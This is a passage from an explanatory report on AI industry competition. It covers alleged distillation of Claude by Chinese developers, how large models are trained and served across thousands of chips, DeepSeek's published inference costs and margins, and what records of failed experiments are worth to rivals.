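Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these claims. It competes with all three companies and used the post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

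Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to disguise their access to its models.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it wrote that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it had not included such text on purpose, but acknowledged that V3 might have learned from other companies' models indirectly. This explanation does not address the later claims about disguised accounts.

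Fortune (2026) asked where the alleged misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic said the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Because trade secret law permits reverse engineering, a company in Anthropic's position may have to rely mainly on its contracts and on blocking accounts.

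It is also unclear how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples in R1's main supervised set. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes about open models, argued that so few would make little difference to a large model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals are large enough to matter more, but a coding agent may use dozens of exchanges on a single task, so the number of complete examples could be much smaller. The counts alone therefore don't support Anthropic's claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

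The evidence about R1 is mixed too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the reasons for DeepSeek's success, but the paper they cite describes DeepSeek distilling its own model into smaller ones. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said he could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought it probably hadn't needed to, because other groups had since obtained strong results with RL alone.

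## Why is training infrastructure a secret of its own?

A rival can learn a lot about a model's post-training from its answers, but almost nothing about the system that trained it. Closed developers publish little about these systems. Google, for example, has reported that Gemini's training now continues on fewer chips after a local failure, but gave no further details, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) note in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Most public knowledge of them comes from Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

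### Why one model needs thousands of chips

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training also needs memory for the gradients and the optimizer state.

Developers can work around a chip's memory limits. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single chip by keeping the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and streaming them to the chip as needed. Time is the harder limit. Llama 3 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule of thumb. Each of Meta's chips ran at about 400 trillion FLOP per second, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. With no interruptions, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days.

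### How developers divide the work

| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What they must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, with its own share of the text | Gradients, after every step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the calculation inside each layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | The output of one block, which is the input to the next |
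| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens, which travel to their chosen experts and back |

Meta combined the first three methods for Llama 3 405B. Eight chips shared the calculations in each layer, and 16 of these groups each held a different block of layers, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Meta trained 128 copies at once on different text, using 16,384 chips in total. For the final training on very long texts, it cut the number of copies to eight and divided each text among 16 sets of chips.

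The best way to split training across chips depends on the network. Tensor parallelism needs constant communication, so Meta kept it inside a single server, where the links are fastest. Data parallelism works over slower links. In the later Meta cluster that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the delay between chips in different buildings was 30 times the delay within a rack.

Pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle, because those holding the last layers must wait for the first results to reach them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (P − 1) ÷ (V × M), where P is the number of groups in the pipeline, M is the number of small batches in each step, and V is the number of separate blocks that each group holds. With 16 groups and 32 small batches, the ratio is 47% if each group holds one block and 12% if it holds four. But more blocks mean more messages.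 Meta wrote software to predict the memory use and speed of different arrangements, and gave the first and last groups one layer fewer because they had extra work.

### How much of a cluster's speed is usable

Utilization is a training run's speed as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. Goodput is the share of time the cluster spends making useful progress, excluding failures, restarts and repeated work. Llama 3 405B ran at 41% utilization on 16,384 chips, and Meta reported goodput above 90%, so Meta got roughly 37% of what its hardware could deliver in theory.

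Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, compared ByteDance's training system with Megatron-LM, the open-source framework on which ByteDance had built it. They trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips. MegaScale reached 55.2% utilization and Megatron-LM 41.2%, so the same chips did about a third more work. A separate test on 256 chips added the improvements one group at a time:

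| Change | Gain in utilization (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simpler layer structure and sparse attention | 5.6 |
| Sending data while the chips calculate | 6.2 |
| Faster versions of individual operations | 1.7 |
| Smaller fixes, such as to data loading | 1.1 |
| Larger batches, with a different optimizer | 3.0 |

Nearly half of the 17.6-point gain came from changing the model or the optimizer. ByteDance checked that these changes did not harm learning, but only on a model with 13 billion parameters. The copy of Megatron-LM it used for comparison was also months old. The comparison probably overstates what a rival would have gained from the software alone. The results date from 2023, and Nvidia has since replaced that generation of chips more than once.

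### How DeepSeek worked around slower chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia had made it for China to comply with American export limits. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because tokens have to travel between chips in every layer that has experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes several responses:

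- **Low precision:** DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This sped up the arithmetic and saved memory.
- **Scheduling:** A method called DualPipe sends data between chips while they calculate, so that they rarely have to wait for it.
- **Custom communication code:** DeepSeek wrote its own software for moving tokens between servers.
- **Memory savings:** DeepSeek reduced memory use enough to do without tensor parallelism, which needs a lot of communication.

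DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. By the six-FLOP rule, each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, compared with about 360 trillion for Llama 3's chips after allowing for lost time. This rough comparison suggests that DeepSeek got nearly as much useful work out of each restricted chip as Meta got out of an unrestricted one.

### What interruptions cost

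Most large training runs need every chip to work at the same time, so one faulty chip can stop the whole run. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. After a failure, training restarts from the latest checkpoint.

Meta's Llama 3 405B training run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. Of the 419 unexpected ones, faulty chips caused 148, chip memory failures 72 and software bugs 54. Software handled nearly all of the recoveries, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

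An unexpected stop therefore came about every 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. This determines how often a developer should save:

1. Suppose that a checkpoint pauses training for C minutes, that the developer saves every T minutes, and that failures come every M minutes on average.
2. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time.
3. A failure destroys T/2 minutes of work on average, because it tends to strike halfway between two checkpoints. This costs a share T/(2M).
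4. The total loss, C/T + T/(2M), is smallest when T = √(2CM). Engineers call this Young's formula.
5. If C is 1 and M is 186, T is √372, or about 19 minutes, and the loss is about 10%.

Faster checkpoints reduce the loss considerably:

| Pause per checkpoint | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |

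The formula leaves out restart time. A ten-minute restart after every failure would take another 5% of training time. Meta reported goodput above 90%, so its checkpoints probably paused training for much less than a minute.

ByteDance later nearly eliminated the pauses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that Megatron-LM's standard method paused training for about 13 seconds, for a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips. ByteDance's method copied the data out while the chips kept working, and paused training for 0.02 seconds. ByteDance also kept spare servers ready to take over. It reported goodput of up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

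### Training on 100,000 chips

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta estimated that a cluster of about 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes on average and take 10 minutes to restart. It would therefore train for 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

They solved this by dividing the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 chips, with a full copy of the model in each group. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 keep training. The returning group copies the latest weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, so it ends the step in the same state as the others.

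Meta tested this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings by deliberately stopping one group. The whole cluster lost about 3 minutes instead of 10. Over 18 minutes, the cluster would lose those 3 minutes, run all 12 groups for 8 minutes and run 11 groups for 7. It would therefore do (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%, of the work it could do without interruptions. (The paper misprints 11/12 as 11/18.) The 80% is calculated from one short test because Meta could not afford to repeat the experiment at that scale.

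The estimate of 18 minutes between failures is also uncertain. Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and goodput of 95% to 97%, on a job with about 32,000 chips. At that interruption rate, a job on 98,000 chips would be interrupted about every 51 minutes, and ordinary ten-minute restarts would reduce goodput to 80%. Either failures increase faster than cluster size, or Meta's estimate for the largest cluster was pessimistic.

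Researchers are already planning for larger clusters. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 600,000 chips and found that a more efficient way of duplicating work cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with plain duplication. They have not tested it on a real cluster of that size.

### Why the know-how is hard to move

A training system is much larger than a data filter's settings. Wan and colleagues give the sizes of some parts of ByteDance's failure-handling software, which add up to about 40,000 lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that large, complex innovations are harder to steal than simple ones.

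The size of an infrastructure codebase protects it well against leaks in conversation but much less against copying, since 40,000 lines of code take up only a few megabytes. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than two thousand pages, including details of the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Many engineers also need access to infrastructure code, which gives a thief more people to target.

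Using the code elsewhere is harder because it depends on other internal systems. ByteDance's system relies on an internal scheduler and database, and Meta trained Llama 3 with its own scheduler, its own storage system and a modified version of Nvidia's communication library. A thief who took only the training code would have to replace these.

The software also has to fit the chips and the model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 60 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the developers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the system to recover it. Correcting a mismatch between number formats in the router made training 13.7% faster.

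ByteDance likewise kept replacing the code during its own runs, and by the end it had raised utilization by 25% for a dense model and 58% for a mixture of experts. These gains look large partly because ByteDance started from deliberately simple code. Still, the larger gain for the mixture of experts fits Wan and colleagues' explanation that public tools already handle dense models well, while mixtures of experts need custom work.

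Operators also learn to recognise faults that produce no error message. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of ByteDance's machines were slow enough to hold back whole runs. They traced a separate, gradual slowdown partly to garbage collection, which frees unused memory.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, is harder still to find. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, such faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of these faults.

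Experience can quickly make training more reliable. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that trained a 104-billion-parameter model and, a month later, a 123-billion-parameter one. The second run lost less work to failures because the team had improved its software and saved checkpoints more often.

Engineers can legally take general skills like these to a new employer. Two of the people who worked on Meta's 100,000-chip system list affiliations with other companies, presumably because they have since left Meta. So hiring is probably a better way to get this knowledge than stealing files.

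### What open tools already supply

Much of the basic technology is public. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on 3,072 chips and reached 52% of peak speed with a trillion-parameter model. Cloud companies also supply some of it. For example, Salpekar and colleagues cite Amazon's public documentation for the method they extended.

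Smaller teams manage with these tools. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes using Nvidia's NeMo framework to train models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and to begin training one with 40 billion, despite hardware failures on a new cluster. *LLM360 K2* describes a training run on 480 chips that had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers and restarted from the latest checkpoint. A lost day wastes far less computing time on 480 chips than on 100,000.

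Private know-how matters most for very large clusters, new chips and mixture-of-experts models, which are what frontier developers use. Even there, Meta and ByteDance have published their main ideas, so the remaining secrets are mostly working code and experience. These could still be valuable. If better software made chips a third more productive, as MegaScale's combined changes did, a developer with $1 billion of computing time would get about $330 million of extra work from it. A rival could make up the difference by buying more chips, but export limits made that harder for DeepSeek, which gave it more reason to use each chip efficiently.

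## How do inference techniques become a private cost advantage?

A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. A technique that halves the compute per answer lets the developer charge less, keep the saving as profit, or serve twice as many customers with the same chips, all without customers seeing the technique.

### What happens when a model answers

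A model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through every layer.

In each layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Recalculating these at every step would waste most of the compute, so the software saves them in a key-value (KV) cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) explains that with this cache, fetching data from memory takes longer than calculating, so memory becomes the main limit on decode speed.

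The cache grows with every token of text. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the arithmetic is:

1. Each layer has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so a token's key takes up 1,024 numbers. Its value takes up another 1,024.
2. The model has 80 layers, which makes 163,840 numbers per token.
3. At 2 bytes per number, that is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.
4. A text of 131,072 tokens therefore needs about 43 GB.

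One long conversation would fill more than half of the 80 GB of fast memory on an Nvidia H100 chip. The model's weights take up another 140 GB, spread over several chips.

### How developers shrink the cache

Llama 3 70B already uses grouped attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. The model has 64 heads but stores only 8 sets. If every head had its own set, the cache would be eight times larger, about 344 GB for the same text.

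DeepSeek's latent attention compresses keys and values further. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores a summary of 512 numbers per token in place of the full keys and values, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Learned weights expand the summary into keys and values. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token in total, compared with 2,048 in Llama 3 70B.

In addition to this kind of compression, later DeepSeek models merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and let some layers reuse the entries of earlier layers. The savings multiply, so for a text of a million tokens, the cache of *DeepSeek-V4* is about 2% of the size of an ordinary grouped-attention cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports another fourfold reduction, to 890 bytes per token.

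| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.12 GB |

The figure for V4.1-Flash leaves out a small additional cache for the most recent tokens, which stops growing once the text is long enough. DeepSeek says the model performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. V4.1-Flash is also a considerably larger model, so the comparison does not prove that the compression does not reduce quality.

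A developer can't simply add latent attention to a finished model, because the model learns the compression during training. Developers therefore have to make design choices that determine much of their serving cost before pretraining starts.

### Sharing chips among users

A chip has to fetch the weights from memory whether it is generating a token for one user or for a hundred. Batching, or processing many users' tokens together, lets those users share a single fetch. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a cost analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer for each token. If tokens chose experts at random, a batch of 10 tokens would use about 70 experts and a batch of 100 would use about 245. Batches have to be larger than that before additional users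 mostly share weights that the chips have already loaded.

A rival could copy DeepSeek's model and software and still have higher costs if it had too few customers to fill its batches.

Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token. SemiAnalysis publishes benchmarks of this trade-off on its InferenceX site. Its pages *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* give the following results for DeepSeek-R1 on three Nvidia chips. The costs assume the hourly prices of large cloud companies.

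| Chip | Tokens per second per chip, if each user gets 50 per second | Highest rate in any setup | Cost per million tokens at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 | $4.38 |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 | $0.34 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 | $0.35 |

The H200 is 13 times as productive as the H100 here, although the two chips calculate at about the same speed. Memory probably explains much of the gap. R1's weights take up about 671 GB at one byte each, and a server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the model has to run across several servers. Eight H200s have more than 1,100 GB, which is enough to hold the weights.

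### Reusing the cache between requests

A service can also keep the cache after it finishes an answer. This matters most for agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model after every action. For example, if an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model would process about 2.55 million input tokens without reuse and 100,000 with perfect reuse.

Storing these caches takes a lot of disk space. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses less by discarding the cache for recent tokens and rebuilding it when the user returns. An exact rebuild would require rerunning one window of recent tokens for each layer, but DeepSeek found that rerunning a single window in total worked almost as well. The stored cache is about one-eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

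### Using fewer digits

The 8-bit numbers that sped up DeepSeek-V3's training also halve the memory its weights need during inference. In Deng and colleagues' tests on two smaller models, training with 8-bit numbers reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache in 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. If the largest number in a group is 9, the scale is 1.5, and a value of 4.7 becomes 3 × 1.5, or 4.5. A group takes 72 bits, including the scale, compared with 128 at 8 bits per number.

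DeepSeek applied the rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt to it. It kept the recent-token cache at 8 bits because that cache was more sensitive to rounding. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either choice in a closed model.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model called a drafter predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The service keeps the predictions before the first wrong one. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the main model has to load its weights once either way.

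DeepSeek-V3's drafter predicts one extra token, which the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the time. Each pass therefore produces 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average, consistent with the 1.8-fold speedup that Deng and colleagues report. They add that drafting slightly reduces the system's total throughput, so it mainly benefits users who want fast answers.

V4.1-Flash's drafter guesses five tokens at a time. If the main model had an 85% chance of accepting each guess after accepting the ones before it, the average pass would produce about 4.2 tokens. It would accept the fifth guess only 44% of the time, so checking that guess would often waste compute. DeepSeek's software estimates each guess's chance of being accepted and uses those estimates, along with how busy the system is, to set how many guesses to check.

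### Separate machines for each stage

Prefill needs a lot of calculation, while decode needs a lot of memory traffic. If the same chips do both, a long prompt from one user can interrupt answers to others. DeepSeek and many other providers therefore run the two on separate groups of machines and pass the cache between them.

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a March 2025 description of its serving system, gives the layout for V3 and R1. Each prefill group had 32 chips with nine routed experts per chip, and each decode group had 144 chips with two per chip. Both layouts hold 288 experts, the model's 256 plus 32 spare copies that spread the load. DeepSeek also balanced the length and number of requests across chips, because one overloaded chip slows the whole group.

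V4.1-Flash's architecture nearly halves prefill computation. Most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, and the model derives the upper layers' long-range cache from the output of layer 20.

Outsiders reproduced much of DeepSeek's 2025 inference system within about two months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s with open-source software. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second, at about $0.20 per million output tokens. DeepSeek had reported 73,700 and 14,800, but the results are only roughly comparable because DeepSeek's input figure included cached tokens, its conversations were longer and its H800 chips had slower links. DeepSeek had also released several of the system's software components along with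 its description, which was help that a closed developer's rivals would lack.

### DeepSeek's 545% margin

*Day 6* also includes accounts for 24 hours of service in late February 2025:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion came from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average servers in use | 226.75, with eight H800 chips each |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
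| Revenue if every token earned R1's price | $562,027 |

The theoretical profit is 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night.

DeepSeek's cost estimate is also based on an assumed rental price of $2, and it leaves out staff, research and training. DeepSeek counted servers only while they were serving customers, because it moved spare ones to research and training at night. If it had charged the service for its peak of 278 servers all day, the margin would have been about 426%. Still, DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost it reported.

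The figures are at least consistent with each other. At the reported speeds, generating 168 billion tokens would take about 131 servers and processing the input about 95, and the total almost exactly matches the reported average. Output tokens therefore took more than half of the servers, although they made up only 22% of the traffic. They cost DeepSeek about $0.30 per million to generate, compared with R1's price of $2.19. Users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. Serving users slowly allows large batches, which probably accounts for part of the low cost.

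Bloomberg's *DeepSeek reveals theoretical 545% profit margins on its AI models* (2025) contrasted DeepSeek's disclosure with the proprietary approach of American rivals such as OpenAI. DeepSeek had a reason to publish a flattering figure, but because its weights were public, others could test whether costs that low were plausible.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

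Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. Newer reasoning models use more tokens per question, so the drop in price per token overstates the saving. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as much, the price of an answer falls only by half. Epoch's data also started earlier, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covered far fewer models per benchmark.

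Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate the contribution of better techniques. They used open-weight models because any company can serve them, so competition should keep profits low. They also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they estimated at 30% a year. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and on problems in the style of the AIME mathematics competition.

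| Sample | GPQA-Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The researchers estimate that algorithmic progress makes inference about three times cheaper each year, with 90% confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 7 for GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 to 8 for the mathematics problems. The estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the price for GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain.

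"Algorithmic" here also includes better training data and distillation, which let a smaller model match a larger one's score, so the threefold gain doesn't come from serving techniques alone. The figure is based on open-weight models, so it leaves out whatever closed developers have kept to themselves.

Running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models are larger and write longer chains of thought. Frontier developers therefore have more reason to reduce inference costs.

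### Why a price cut doesn't reveal its cause

A developer that halves its price may have found a better technique, but there are at least four other explanations:

- **Hardware:** The same model cost 13 times less per token on an H200 than on an H100 in SemiAnalysis's tests.
- **A smaller model:** A developer can distill a large model into a cheaper one and sell it under a similar name.
- **Slower service:** Larger batches reduce the cost of each token but make users wait longer.
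- **A lower margin:** By its own theoretical figures, DeepSeek could have cut R1's prices by 84% without any new technique and still covered its computing costs.

Margins seem to have affected prices. In the comparison above, prices for the mathematics problems fell about 2.5 times faster when the sample included closed models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to competition. But closed developers may also have improved their private techniques faster, and prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

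Software work can make the same model much cheaper to run on the same chip. SemiAnalysis reported that AMD's engineers improved DeepSeek V4's performance on AMD chips more than 100-fold within 26 days of the model's release, though most of the gain came from fixing software that had worked badly at launch. NVIDIA says that Baseten, a company that serves models for others, used proprietary software changes to get up to 50% more tokens per second from DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA has an interest in this because it sells the chips involved, but the claim is a plausible example of private know-how about running a public model.

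### What closed developers withhold, and what customers can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the cache size per token, number formats, batch sizes or cost per token of their current flagship models. Customers can see prices and time the responses. If cached input is discounted or a repeated prompt gets a faster reply, they can tell that the developer reuses caches, but not how large the caches are or how the developer stores them.

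A model's output speed can rule out some explanations of how its developer runs it. Deng and colleagues calculated that, without drafting, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for each user over the type of network they considered, because tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every layer. On a faster Nvidia system, the theoretical limit was about 1,200. A customer who measured 150 tokens per second from a closed model of similar design could conclude that the developer had a faster network, used drafting or ran smaller batches, but couldn't tell which.

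A rival that learned an inference technique might still be unable to use it. Much of DeepSeek's latest saving depends on how it trained the model, so its serving code would be of limited use to a company whose model stores ordinary keys and values. Batching and scheduling software is easier to move to another model, and open-source projects already supply good versions of it.

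## What are failed experiments and internal tests worth?

A record of failed experiments is useful to more rivals than serving code, because any developer with similar ideas can use the record to skip tests. Serving code helps only a rival whose model it fits.

### What a list of failures saves

Suppose a developer has 20 ideas for its next model, two of which would help, and each test uses 1% of the compute of the final training run. Testing all 20 uses 20% of a run. A rival that already knows which two help tests only those, to fit them to its own model, and saves 18% of a run, or $90 million if a run costs $500 million.

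In this example, a list of the two successes is worth as much as a list of the 18 failures. The failures have separate value when the rival's knowledge is incomplete. A rival that learns of ten failures can skip ten tests without knowing what works. A rival that copies both successes from a published model may still use compute testing the other 18 ideas, because the model doesn't show that someone has already tried them.

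Small tests can also give wrong answers. If each one is right 90% of the time, then on average 1.8 of the two good ideas pass, and so do 1.8 of the 18 bad ones. The developer has to test those 3.6 ideas again in larger trials, which might cost 5% of a run each:

| | Developer | Rival that knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests at 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Larger tests at 5% | 18% | 10% |
| Total | 38% | 12% |

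The rival now saves 26% of a run. The developer also has a one-in-ten chance of discarding each good idea after its small test.

A method that fails on small models may still work on larger ones, as DeepSeek found while developing R1. The *Nature* version of its paper describes early RL experiments on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their scores on the AIME mathematics test did not improve meaningfully, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL worked once DeepSeek moved to larger models. A rival with only the early records might have dropped the method that produced R1. In Meta's tests, by contrast, annealing helped a small model but hardly helped a large one. A list of failures is therefore much less useful without the model sizes, data and settings, and it loses value as models grow.

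### How much compute goes to experiments

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 excluded earlier research and ablations, and the company has not published what that work cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three other companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute was split between final training runs and other work. Two of the three, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs of the released models had cost and compared that with total R&D compute spending.

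| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figures are the least direct. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips working for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest values give about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The exact share is uncertain,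 but the final runs very probably accounted for less than half of the spending.

The remaining 90% of the spending went to synthetic data, unreleased models and successful experiments as well as failed ones. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but its final-run share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $9 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI, to about $19 billion for 2026, according to a projection that Barber and Denain cite.

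### Failures that developers have published

DeepSeek's first report on R1 described two methods that it had tried and abandoned:

- **Process reward models** score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and it expected the model being trained to exploit the scorer's mistakes.
- **Monte Carlo tree search** explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek had a model break its answers into parts and search among them, guided by a second model that estimated their value. But text has far more possible continuations than a game of chess. Limits on the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and the second model was hard to train.

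DeepSeek's report that two methods had failed saved other researchers work, because many who were trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 had bet on one or the other. DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove the methods could not work. It published few of the settings, so readers cannot tell whether a better-tuned attempt would have succeeded.

Open projects have published more detail about their daily work. In 2022 Meta released the engineers' logbook for its model OPT-175B. The engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. At one point they replaced the optimizer, AdamW, with a simpler one, saw progress stall and changed back. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, announces experiments publicly before running them. When its 32-billion-parameter model suffered repeated jumps in loss, the team tried several repairs, including a switch to the Muon optimizer.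 Those failed, so the team changed the attention calculation.

The Allen Institute for AI released training logs with Olmo 3. Such logs mostly record the problems of one chosen design. They seldom cover the ideas a team dropped before the run began, which is the information a rival would most want. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published neither training logs nor records of dropped ideas for their current flagship models.

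### Why private tests became more valuable

To tell whether an idea has failed, a developer needs tests that can detect small gains, that the model has not seen during training, and whose scores rise when the model becomes more useful.

Small gains are hard to detect. If two versions of a model each answer 500 questions and get about half right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 3 percentage points, so chance would hide a one-point improvement. Detecting that improvement at two standard errors would take about 20,000 questions per version, although comparing the two versions question by question would take fewer.

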